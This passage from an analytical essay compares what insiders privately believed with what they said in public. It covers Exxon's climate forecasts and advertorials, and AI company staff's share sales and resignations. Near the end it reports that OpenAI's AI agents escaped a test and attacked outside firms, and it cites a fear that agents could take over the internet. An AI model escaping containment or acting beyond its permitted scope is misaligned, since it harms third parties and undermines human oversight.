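| Each graph or table counted once | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Of the six projections that failed the first comparison, two forecast too much warming and four too little. The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government models from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C, a difference within the margin of error.

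A vague forecast can pass a test of this kind because it has a wide margin of error. The researchers therefore also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of forecasting no change)

Suppose the temperature rises by 0.20°C per decade. A projection of 0.25°C is off by 0.05°C, which is a quarter of the 0.20°C error from assuming no warming, so it scores 75%. A projection of 0.40°C scores zero because it is also off by 0.20°C.

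The company's projections scored 67% on average in both comparisons, close to the 69% that an earlier study found for the academic and government models. The best was a 1985 projection that scored 99% for warming per decade. The 1982 graph scored 82%, although it narrowly failed the test of accuracy. The earliest projection, from 1977, greatly overestimated the warming and did worse than a forecast of no change.

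These 16 results are not all independent, since seven of the projections came from a single model in 1985. Two of the projections were also among the 18 academic and government ones, although Supran and colleagues report that leaving those two out made almost no difference. The study is good evidence that Exxon's scientists were as well informed as their academic peers, but weaker evidence that they had any special insight.

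A forecast's accuracy also doesn't show how confident anyone was in it at the time. A manager who read the 1982 briefing could not check it against the next 37 years, but he could see that the company's scientists had only limited doubts. They were unsure how much warming to expect, but never suggested that there would be none. Their projections had an uncertainty of about 21% either way, compared with 16% for the independent models.

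### Public statements about the same science

ExxonMobil's leaders often described the science as much less certain than this. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". The table lists other public positions alongside the work of the company's scientists.

| Subject | The company's scientists | In public |
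|---|---|---|
| Whether models are useful | The 1982 graph gives the difference in warming between 450 and 600 parts per million | In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, says nobody really knows what that difference would be because the models "simply are not that good" |
| A coming ice age | In 1977 James Black tells Exxon's management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | In 1997 Raymond says that some of those now predicting global warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
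| When human influence would show | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 expect it to be detectable around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company says that uncertainties still limit its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change |
| How much carbon people can safely burn | Five studies from 1982 to 2005 produce estimates that overlap with modern ones | Supran and colleagues know of no warning to investors or the public about this limit |

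The statement about human influence is the hardest of these to defend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on global temperatures, which was within the range of dates Exxon's scientists had predicted. In 1990 a spokesman could truthfully have said that nobody had yet detected the effect, since the company's own scientists did not expect detection that early. By 2004 a spokesman needed a reason to reject both the IPCC's finding and the company's own forecast.

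Raymond's remark about the ice age was misleading, but about 14% of relevant papers between 1965 and 1977 did predict cooling, according to a review that Supran and colleagues cite. Silence about the carbon limit is even weaker evidence, because a manager could have read the estimates and assumed that governments would never enforce one.

These contrasts don't show what Raymond or Tillerson had read. Raymond became chief executive of Exxon in 1993, more than ten years after the briefing, and Tillerson took over ExxonMobil in 2006. (The study describes Raymond as the head of Mobil in 1997, but he was running Exxon.) Both employed climate scientists and could have asked them. That makes honest ignorance unlikely, but an executive can listen to his scientists and sincerely think they trust their models too much.

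An internal memo from 1988 is closer to evidence of intent. It set out a public affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, which resembles the tobacco industry's use of doubt. Whoever wrote it had decided what the public should hear, but may also have believed that the uncertainty was important, since people can choose to emphasise things they think are true.

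### Memos, papers and newspaper advertisements

Critics can pick the worst of quotations like these, as they can with the bankers' e-mails. ExxonMobil accused its critics of doing this and invited the public to read all the documents. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, classified 187 documents by whether they expressed acceptance or doubt that humans were warming the planet.

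The public side of the comparison consisted of advertorials, paid advertisements written in the style of editorials. Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran them regularly in *The New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes searched for advertorials they had missed and published revised figures in a 2020 addendum. They calculated each percentage only from documents that took a position.

| Type of document | Number that took a position | Accepted that humans cause warming |
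|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and industry reports | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Advertorials, 1989–2004 | 39 of 457 search results | 21% |

Of the 39 advertorials, 28 (72%) expressed doubt. The original study, which covered fewer advertorials, put this share at 81%. With either figure, the difference between the advertorials and the scientific papers is far too large to be due to chance.

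ExxonMobil objected that the study had conflated two separate companies. The internal documents came from Exxon, while Mobil had placed the advertorials that appeared before the merger. This objection is serious for a study of private belief, because a copywriter at Mobil in 1993 had no access to Exxon's files. It matters less to the study's main argument that the merged company inherited responsibility for both companies' actions.

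Supran and Oreskes reply that Mobil was doing mainstream climate research before the merger, and that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public. The objection doesn't apply to advertisements that ExxonMobil ran after the merger. In one from 2000, the company criticised a US government assessment of climate change for relying on "unreliable models". Its own scientists were still publishing projections from climate models three years later.

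This study is less open to accusations of cherry-picking than a list of quotations would be, because ExxonMobil had released 22 of the 32 internal documents and the researchers took nearly all of the papers from the company's list of publications. But 32 documents are a tiny part of what a company of that size wrote over two decades, and nobody outside it knows whether the unpublished memos would show more acceptance or more doubt.

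The percentages do not account for when the documents were written. Only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position date from 1989 to 2004, when most of the advertorials appeared. The comparison is therefore mainly between what Exxon's staff wrote in the late 1970s and 1980s and what the companies told newspaper readers afterwards. The peer-reviewed papers fill this gap, because company scientists published many of them while the advertisements were running, but they show only what the scientists thought, not what managers thought.

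ExxonMobil's best defence is that its scientists published openly. A company determined to hide the danger would hardly have let them do so, and their papers helped other researchers understand it. This is good evidence that ExxonMobil didn't plan to conceal the science from other scientists, but it doesn't excuse the advertorials, since few newspaper readers would have seen a technical paper on ocean heat storage. Mulvey (2017), in *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again*, quotes the researchers' summary of their study, that the company "contributed quietly to climate science and loudly to raising doubts about it".

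Open publication also fits sincere doubt among managers better than it fits a conspiracy. An executive who thought the greenhouse effect was one contested theory among several would have seen no harm in letting his staff study it, whereas privately accepting it would have given him more reason to restrict them, as cigarette company lawyers did with their scientists.

From 2005, the company's advertorials increasingly accepted the problem by discussing how to reduce emissions, but this does not suggest a change of mind. Of the 15 that accepted it this way, 14 never addressed whether humans were causing warming, and 13 referred to "risk" or "risks". Someone could write such sentences whatever they believed, and a lawyer worried about admissions would probably have preferred them.

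### What the New York trial decided

Only one of the well-known climate cases against ExxonMobil has reached a verdict after a full trial, and the company won it. New York's attorney general sued in October 2018, accusing ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it planned for future climate regulation. The company had told investors that its planning included a cost for carbon emissions, but the state said it used lower figures internally, which made its projects look safer.

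The trial began in October 2019, and Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil that December. He found that the state had not shown that the company's statements would have misled a reasonable investor. By then the state had dropped the claims that required it to prove intent, so it lost even with less to prove. The ruling counts in ExxonMobil's favour on the accounting question.

The judgment provides little evidence of what executives privately believed. Ostrager wrote that he was deciding a securities fraud case and not a climate change case, and he did not rule on whether the company had described climate science honestly. The carbon costs would not have settled that question anyway, because they reflect what a company expects governments to do. An executive who thinks global warming is exaggerated may still expect governments to tax carbon.

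### The deception suits in 2025 and 2026

According to Woodruff's *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*, state and local governments have filed more than 30 other suits over climate change. Most accuse oil companies of deceiving the public. The courts have spent years deciding whether these cases may go ahead, and have hardly begun to examine what the companies' staff believed.

The most important of them began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor. The US Supreme Court heard arguments in the case on 5 October 2026. The justices discussed whether federal law blocks such suits and whether the case had reached them too early. They did not consider whether the companies had lied (Aspen Public Radio, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito recused himself, so a four–four tie is possible and would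 let Boulder's case continue.

Justice Elena Kagan asked the companies' lawyer how the suit differed from those against tobacco companies. He answered that the tobacco cases involved a more traditional claim of misrepresentation and a more direct injury to consumers. Kagan was not persuaded, and pointed out that a lot of Boulder's complaint was about misrepresentations.

Lower courts have disagreed. In January 2025, a trial judge dismissed New York City's consumer protection suit against ExxonMobil, Shell and BP. The judge ruled that the city could not claim both that consumers cared about the link between fossil fuels and climate change and that the companies had deceived them by failing to mention it. An appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal on 8 October 2026 (Bahn, Solorzano and Poncia, 2026, *Enviro Marketing Lessons From NY Greenwashing Ruling*). This reasoning concerns what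 the public knew, so a company could win with it even if its executives had never believed their own advertisements.

An Oregon judge ruled the other way on 2 November. She let claims for fraud, negligence, trespass and public nuisance go forward against nearly all the defendants in a suit seeking more than $51 billion, according to the plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026). Judges at this stage decide whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so her order is not a finding that anyone lied.

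The federal government supported the companies in the Boulder case. In December the Federal Trade Commission also sided with them, telling a court in Washington, D.C., that the district's suit was attacking "puffery" and alleged omissions that do not amount to deception (Lotshaw, 2026). A trial that would test the evidence may not take place for some time. A judge in Washington state has set a February 2028 trial date for the suits of two Native American tribes, though the companies had asked for October 2029, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

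Massachusetts has so far done the most to uncover new documents. Its attorney general sued ExxonMobil in 2019 for deceiving consumers and investors. In April 2026 the state filed evidence to support its request to question more witnesses. *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, 2026) reports that ExxonMobil called the request a "massive fishing expedition" into hundreds of topics, some nearly 50 years old. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that by October the state's filings included more documents on the company's internal deliberations.

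The April filing included testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist who had worked on ExxonMobil's programme to make fuel from algae. A 2018 press release presented the fuel as a climate solution that the company would soon produce on a large scale. Weissman testified that every clause of the statement in question was "patently false" and added, "And I told them so." Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article by a critic of the industry, quotes this exchange.

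If Weissman's account is right, it connects someone who knew the facts to the people who made the public statements, which most of the climate documents don't do. But it is one man's recollection, and his colleagues may have been sincerely more hopeful than he was about a technology they had spent years developing. His testimony also concerns the prospects of algae fuel, so it can't show what anyone at the company thought about global warming.

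### Building for a warmer climate

How a company spends its own money can show what it believes, as it can for a person. Oil companies own platforms that rising seas could flood and pipelines that thawing ground could damage. If they spent money to protect these while telling the public that global warming was speculation, at least their engineers must have taken it seriously.

In December 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation with Columbia University's journalism school into how oil companies had prepared for warming. In 1989 Shell raised the planned height of a North Sea gas platform by a metre or two to allow for higher seas. In the mid-1990s the engineers of a gas project off Nova Scotia, whose owners included Mobil, Shell and Exxon's Canadian subsidiary Imperial Oil, assumed in their design that global warming would raise the sea level by half a metre. Mobil was placing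 advertisements that questioned the science in the same decade, so its part in this project is more telling than a comparison of its advertisements with the memos of Exxon, then a different company.

The Massachusetts filing contains a 1992 Exxon paper on oil operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. According to the paper, drilling there would become easier and cheaper if the ice thinned as predicted. Truthout presents this as proof of a sophisticated understanding of warming. The paper shows that someone at the company thought the forecasts worth analysing, but its conclusion is conditional, and it is a study rather than a decision to spend money.

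Even a decision to spend money can reveal little about what the person who made it believed. Suppose that raising a platform costs $10 million and prevents $200 million of damage if warming raises the sea level. Raising it is worthwhile if the chance of that rise is above 5%. An engineer who put the chance at 90% and a sceptical colleague who put it at 10% would both approve the change. As in the earlier arithmetic on house purchases, the decision is therefore almost no evidence of which view the person who made it held.

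The same sceptic could consistently oppose a carbon tax. If he thought the tax would cost the company billions, a 10% chance of serious warming might not persuade him to support it, though it would easily justify building a taller platform. But he could not honestly call the forecasts "sheer speculation" while spending money to protect against the warming they predicted. The engineering evidence therefore counts against the most dismissive public statements, but insiders could still have had considerable sincere doubts.

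The known examples of oil companies allowing for climate change when they designed platforms and pipelines are a handful of cases that journalists and lawyers went looking for. A fairer test would compare the allowances in all the platforms and pipelines the companies built in the 1990s with those that ports, navies and coastal engineers were making at the time. If the oil companies allowed for more warming than other builders did, they probably believed more than they admitted, but equal allowances may only reflect normal engineering practice.

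### What oil-industry professionals think

Engineers and geologists run much of the oil business but do not write its advertisements. The best-known study of their views is Lefsrud and Meyer's *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), which uses 1,077 replies to a survey of professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, Canada, where the petroleum industry is the largest employer of both. Lefsrud and Meyer sorted most of the respondents into five groups by how they explained climate change and what they wanted done about it.

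| Group | Share of respondents | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Kyoto | 36% | Humans are the main cause, and governments should act |
| Nature is overwhelming | 24% | The changes are natural cycles and pose little risk |
| Fatalists | 17% | Causes are both human and natural, and there is little point in acting |
| Economic responsibility | 10% | The real cause is unknown, and regulation would harm the economy |
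| Regulation activists | 5% | Causes are both human and natural, and more regulation is needed |

The largest group, though not a majority, accepted the scientific consensus. Sceptics were more common in oil and gas companies and in senior posts. The survey was anonymous, so respondents had nothing obvious to gain by pretending, and their answers are better evidence of private belief than an advertorial is. The answers suggest that many people in the industry sincerely doubted the conclusions of climate scientists, including some who worked for oil companies.

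We can't infer from the percentages how common such doubt was. Only a small fraction of the professional association's tens of thousands of members replied, and Lefsrud and Meyer warned against treating the sample as representative. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey about a political dispute. If 20% of the members were sceptics, and 5% of sceptics replied but only 2% of everyone else did, sceptics would make up 38% of the replies, nearly double their share of the membership.

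Several things could explain the link between climate scepticism and working in oil. The simplest is selection, since young engineers who worry about the climate may turn down oil jobs that less worried engineers would take for the pay.

Conversion is also plausible. A petroleum geologist of 50 has skills useful in only one industry, which in Bénabou's model gives him a reason to reject bad news about it. He also hears mostly from colleagues in the same position. Conversion could explain why doubt was more common among senior staff, but so could their age, or a tendency for doubters to stay and be promoted while worried employees leave.

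Professional training may matter independently of the money. Geologists study ice ages and warm periods that happened long before anyone burned oil, so they can easily come to believe that nature overwhelms human influence. Comparing petroleum geologists with geologists who work for museums or water authorities would help to separate the effect of training from the effect of pay. A single survey like the one in Alberta can't show whether people who already doubt human-caused climate change choose oil jobs or become doubtful after taking them. To find out, researchers would need to survey students before their first job and again ten years later.

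More recent surveys have mostly asked oil workers about their careers. In 2020 a group of environmental organisations that included Platform and Greenpeace surveyed 1,383 British offshore workers and found that more than four in five would consider a job outside oil and gas. This may have more to do with layoffs and falling oil prices than with climate change. Workers can leave the industry because they fear for their jobs, or stay for the pay, whether or not they think the climate is in danger.

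The Alberta answers help explain how one company could produce both accurate forecasts and dismissive speeches. Exxon's climate scientists worked with academics and had to satisfy journal reviewers, who would have noticed if the scientists had ignored inconvenient results. The people who found and sold the oil were promoted for doing that well, and no one corrected their opinions about the atmosphere. Scientists in one department could therefore produce accurate work while people in another sincerely doubted it, even after being briefed.

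This possibility does not clear Raymond or Tillerson, because they were responsible for both departments. What the climate scientists told each man while he was in charge, and how he replied, would be better evidence of what he believed. Raymond was probably sincere if he argued with his scientists in private as he did in public. It would be knowing denial if he accepted their forecasts in planning meetings but called them speculation in speeches.

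## AI developers: what staff and founders do with their own shares and careers

People who work for AI companies can be optimistic about their employer's profits but not about the safety of its products. An engineer may expect her company to earn enormous sums and also think that AI could one day kill everyone. Whether she keeps or sells her shares is mainly evidence of her view of the profits. Her view of the danger is more likely to affect how much she saves and whether she keeps the job.

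### OpenAI's employee sale

In October 2025 OpenAI held a tender offer, which let current and former employees sell some of their shares to investors. More than 600 of them sold shares worth $6.6 billion in total, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. About 75 sold $30 million each, the most that OpenAI allowed. Those 75 accounted for about a third of the money, and the others sold about $8 million each on average.

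These sums are huge, but they don't show what fraction of their shares people sold, or how many eligible employees sold nothing. The cap also hides large differences between sellers. An employee with $40 million in shares who sold $30 million kept a quarter of them, while one with $1 billion who sold the same amount kept 97%. Both would be among the 75, although the first seems much keener to sell.

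Many of the sellers also had little chance to sell before October 2025. OpenAI made employees wait two years before selling, so this sale was the first opportunity for many who had joined after ChatGPT came out. Earlier sales had a $10 million limit, which had frustrated some of the top researchers. Some of the October selling was therefore delayed from previous years and isn't good evidence of what people thought of the company that month.

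Even a confident employee has a good reason to sell. Suppose her only wealth is $20 million in shares, which she thinks are equally likely to triple in value or become worthless. If she keeps them all, she has an even chance of $60 million or nothing, an average of $30 million. If she sells half, she has an even chance of $40 million or $10 million, an average of $25 million. She thinks the shares are worth 50% more than buyers are paying, but she might well sell half of them anyway to be sure of $10 million.

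The most informative test of the bank executives compared their share sales at 170 banks with how each bank did later. There are too few large AI developers to repeat the test. A researcher with access to one company's records could instead compare employees who had similar amounts of stock and had waited equally long to sell. If those who worked on the newest models sold less than those in the legal department, they were probably more optimistic about the company's prospects.

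### Who sold in Anthropic's offering

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share and said that existing shareholders would supply 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares on offer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the company's prospectus, lists sales of 3,378,378 shares by each of the seven founders. These sales add up to the number in the announcement, so no other existing shareholder sold in the offering itself.

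The table also includes trades by other insiders.

| | Shares | Price | Share of holding sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each founder | Sold 3,378,378 to the banks running the offering | $83 | About 1.4% |
| Krishna Rao, finance chief | Sold 830,000 on the market on 27 November | About $90.60 | About 5%, counting options |
| Chris Liddell, director | Bought 60,240 in the offering | $83 | None |
| Other staff | Could sell from the first day of trading, but do not have to report it | Unknown | Unknown |

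Each founder's sale came to about $280 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, reported their sales to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 23 November, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*, an ANI report published by Asianet Newsable.

Anthropic's founders sold shares at a price fixed before the public could trade, so the order of events does not support the headline of Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026). Tangermann suggests that the founders "saw the writing on the wall", though he accepts that nobody can determine their motives. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 on 24 November (Novaknown, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*, 2026). By 1 December they had recovered to $110.76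 (MarketBeat, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock*).

By 10 November, when an amended filing gave a price range of $70 to $78, the founders had also decided how much to sell. At the midpoint of $74, 3,378,378 shares come to almost exactly $250 million. The founders seem to have chosen a round sum for each person and worked out the number of shares from it.

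Investors knew some sales were coming, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had said on 26 October that existing shareholders would sell. That disclosure is different from a trading plan, which fixes a schedule of sales months in advance. Dario Amodei's filing does not mention such a plan, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO 达里奥 · 阿莫代伊出售 337.8 万股股票，IPO 当天套现约 2.8 亿美元* (2026). The sales therefore reflect a decision the founders made in the weeks before the offering, with full knowledge of the company's position.

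It is hard to infer any one founder's belief from that decision. All seven sold the same number of shares although their holdings differed slightly, so they probably decided together, and any of them may have preferred to sell far more or nothing at all.

### Tax, giving and control

Tax on share awards is a poor explanation for these sales, at least for Dario Amodei, though some other innocent reasons fit better. Anthropic withheld 345,011 of his shares on 19 November to cover income tax on stock he had received as pay, so he did not need the $280 million for that bill.

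Charity is a more plausible motive for selling, but it can also be a reason to hold. The founders have said they intend to give away 80% of their stakes, a promise that 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) describes as voluntary and revocable. American donors can usually avoid the tax on a sale by giving shares instead of cash, so founders who mean to keep the promise have a tax reason to hold their shares until they donate them. Charitable funds already hold 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei can vote, more than he sold in the offering. Some OpenAI employees also put shares into charitable funds after selling up to the cap.

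Fear of losing control is another common reason for founders to keep their shares, but it hardly applies here. The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on the company's profits, so they could sell their ordinary shares and still outvote other shareholders on most questions. However, a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board.

The founders had agreed to a lock-up, a period after the offering in which insiders may not sell. They can sell another 29% of their shares about 180 days after the shares began trading. But they chose how much to sell in the offering itself, and they could probably have found buyers for many more shares, since investors ordered about six times as many as were available. That they didn't sell more is mild evidence that they did not expect the price to collapse soon, though they may have held back to avoid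 alarming investors.

The evidence is only mild because a founder who privately thought the shares overpriced could sell $280 million worth, hold the other 98.6% and have enough from the sale to keep a family rich for life. An engineer with $3 million in shares and no house would be a better subject for the own-account test, because a fall in the price could change how she lives.

### The finance chief and the rest of the staff

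Rao sold nothing in the offering but sold shares worth about $75 million eight days after trading began. His *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them the same day. He kept 2,016,100 shares, some of them promised as future pay, and options on another 12.6 million. Counting all of these, he sold about 5% of his holdings. MarketBeat's figure of a 29% cut in his ownership leaves out the remaining options.

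Rao sold almost 9% of the 9.5 million shares that the prospectus listed for him, which may have been nearly as much as he was allowed to sell. The lock-up initially let insiders other than the founders sell 10% of their restricted shares. If that limit was based on the 9.5 million shares, the small size of his sale is weak evidence of how much he wanted to keep. The box for pre-arranged plans on his form is unmarked, so he probably chose the day himself. He would have made more by waiting, since the price was about $20 higher two trading days later.

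Liddell's purchase, worth about $5 million, is weak evidence of optimism. So many investors were unable to get shares at $83 that anyone who got them could reasonably hope for a quick profit.

Nobody outside the company knows how many ordinary employees sold. Together with other non-founder insiders, they could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Some may already have had enough cash from earlier sales. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic had arranged buybacks and employee sales worth billions of dollars while it was private. An employee who sold in an earlier round and kept their remaining shares in November might look confident to someone who saw only the later decision.

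### Why shares say little about catastrophe

Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he still holds about $20 billion of shares in a company that builds it. Keeping the shares does not show that he disbelieves his warnings, because someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe could have just as much reason to keep them.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that makes shares and cash equally worthless, for example by killing everyone. Let V be what a person's shares will be worth on average if there is no catastrophe, and C the cash he could have instead. Then:

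value of holding shares = (1 − p) × V

value of holding cash = (1 − p) × C

The factor (1 − p) is the same in both lines, so the shares are the better choice whenever V is greater than C, whatever p is. Suppose V is $120 and C is $100.

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of shares | Value of cash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × $120 = $108 | 0.9 × $100 = $90 |
| 50% | 0.5 × $120 = $60 | 0.5 × $100 = $50 |

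The shares are worth 20% more than the cash in both rows. An employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should therefore make the same choice as one who puts it at 10%, if they agree about profits. The argument also works for people who dislike financial risk, if V and C stand for the satisfaction they expect from the shares and the cash.

The result changes if a disaster would ruin the company but not the rest of the economy. For example, an AI system might cause a serious accident, and governments might ban the company's products in response. Cash would then keep its value, so the employee would compare (1 − p) × V with C. At a 10% risk, the shares in the example are worth $108 and he should keep them. At 50%, they are worth $60 and he should sell. The two choices are equally good when the risk is one in six.

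Share sales can therefore be evidence of what insiders think about accidents and regulation. These risks already affect companies' plans. Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its own share offering until 2027, partly because of growing doubts about the safety of AI models. But an employee who sold his shares because he feared a ban might still think human extinction very unlikely.

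People who fear an AI catastrophe could even hold more shares than those who don't. Someone who thinks AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity probably also thinks it will be able to do most kinds of paid work. He will then expect enormous profits if things go well, so his V is higher than that of a colleague who thinks AI is overrated. That colleague is less afraid but has more reason to sell.

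### Spending and saving

People who think they may not live to enjoy their savings have a reason to spend more now. To see how large the effect might be, imagine someone dividing her wealth between this decade and the next, with no interest and nobody to leave money to. Suppose that doubling her spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction, however much she was spending before. She then wants to maximise:

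log(spending now) + (1 − p) × log(spending later)

The best plan is to spend a fraction 1 ÷ (2 − p) of her wealth in the first decade, where p is the chance she gives to a catastrophe before the second decade. If she has $1 million, she should spend $500,000 if she sees no risk, about $526,000 if she puts the chance at 10%, and about $667,000 if she puts it at 50%.

So p has a small indirect effect on share sales, because someone who wants to spend more now may have to sell shares to do it. But she should still compare V with C when choosing between shares and cash for the rest of her money.

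Spending is a better guide than shareholding to what people think about catastrophe, but it is imprecise. The difference in spending between someone who expects no risk and someone who expects a 10% risk is only $26,000 over ten years, much less than the cost of having a child or moving to a bigger house. A researcher would therefore need records for many people and a control group of well-paid engineers outside AI. Records of pension contributions would be especially useful, since people usually can't withdraw that money until they are old. Founders would be poor subjects because they couldn't spend most of their wealth, whatever they believed.

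Some worried employees might sell their shares so they can donate sooner. If they thought AI safety research could prevent a catastrophe, they would want to fund it while there was still time. Outsiders could not distinguish them from colleagues who sold because they had lost confidence in the company.

### Why quitting is not like refusing to smoke

An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe can't protect herself by resigning, because the catastrophe would kill her wherever she worked, whereas a tobacco executive who believed that cigarettes caused cancer could lower his own risk by not smoking.

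Suppose an employee at an AI company puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 10%, and thinks that her leaving would slow the company enough to lower that chance by one in a million. Few people who cared only about themselves would give up a very large salary to cut their own risk of death from 10% to 9.9999%. But the same reduction would save, on average, 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, so if she gives every life equal weight, leaving looks like a duty.

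Her decision therefore depends on how much she thinks her own work changes the risk, and on how much she cares about strangers. The overall level of risk matters much less. A colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may stay because he thinks someone equally good would replace him. Another may have joined because he thought the risk was high and hoped to reduce it.

In Bénabou's model, people are more prone to denial when they can do little to change the outcome, as is true of most AI staff. But staff who are not in denial may also stay, so whether someone stays is poor evidence of whether they are in denial.

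### People who left at a cost

A resignation is better evidence of belief if the person expects it to cost them a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares he had already earned, which he estimated would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

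Kokotajlo expected to lose his shares when he made his choice, so OpenAI's later statement that it would not take back former employees' shares does not weaken the evidence. He could have resigned and kept the shares by signing, so the large sacrifice was in refusing to sign. His refusal is strong evidence that he thought it important to be free to criticise OpenAI, and so that his concern about the company was sincere. It does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

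Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested and become his to keep. The share offering was about two months away. How much he sacrificed depends on how many shares he gave up and what he could earn elsewhere, but if he had doubted his own warning, it would have been easier to wait for the shares to vest and then leave quietly.

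People who expect a catastrophe also lose less by leaving, because they expect to enjoy the money only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. By the earlier formula, giving up $10 million in future shares costs $9 million on average to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and $5 million to someone who puts it at 50%. Even if everyone cares equally about money, the people who are most afraid are therefore more likely to resign at a financial cost.

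Leaving can also bring rewards, such as public attention, donors for a new organisation or the respect of friends. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* mentions a researcher's high-profile resignation from Anthropic as one reason for growing public concern about AI. It also notes that Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which has since made him a multi-billionaire. He may have left for sincere reasons, but the money he has made since makes his departure much weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's.

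Staying at a company reveals very little about what an employee believes, even when a colleague's resignation shows what that person believed. Suppose 30% of a company's staff are very worried about catastrophe, and that each year 2% of the worried staff and 0.2% of the others resign even though they lose a lot by leaving. Someone who resigns has an 81% chance of being one of the worried. For someone who stays, the chance falls only from 30% to 29.6%. A company could therefore have hundreds of very worried employees and lose only a few of them in a year.

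Staff who stay may be waiting for their shares to vest or prefer to argue for caution from inside, and some sign public letters instead of leaving. Money is a weaker explanation for the 75 or so people who sold the full $30 million at OpenAI, since they could have afforded never to work again. If many of them were still there a year later, they probably wanted to do the work, though some may have stayed for shares they had yet to sell. Researchers could learn more by asking those who stayed whether they thought the work was safe or thought it was dangerous and hoped to make it safer.

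## AI developers: internal records, private views and public statements

The tobacco and oil companies played down dangers that their own scientists had described. Several heads of AI companies, by contrast, say in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they keep building it. An internal memo calling AI dangerous would therefore reveal much less than a cigarette company's memo calling smoking dangerous. Private records could still show that AI leaders think the danger is greater or closer than they admit, or that some who sound alarmed in public are fairly relaxed in private.

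### What the leaders say in public

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, OpenAI had revealed in July that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

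He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic countries, and eventually the whole world, to coordinate on the pace of development, but he did not propose to stop training models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt, and had called the July attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September he endorsed Amodei's call and said publicly that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

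Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed. In a post on 15 September he said that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety required it, so the industry did not need an agreement. According to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), his reasons were that customers do not want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same.

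A memo from Meta's files would contradict Zuckerberg's post if it showed that he thought liability too weak to restrain AI companies. A memo expressing concern about AI's dangers would not, because he was not denying that AI could be dangerous. Liability may be too weak for the worst cases, because the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $1 trillion, a court could make it pay for at most a fifth of the harm.

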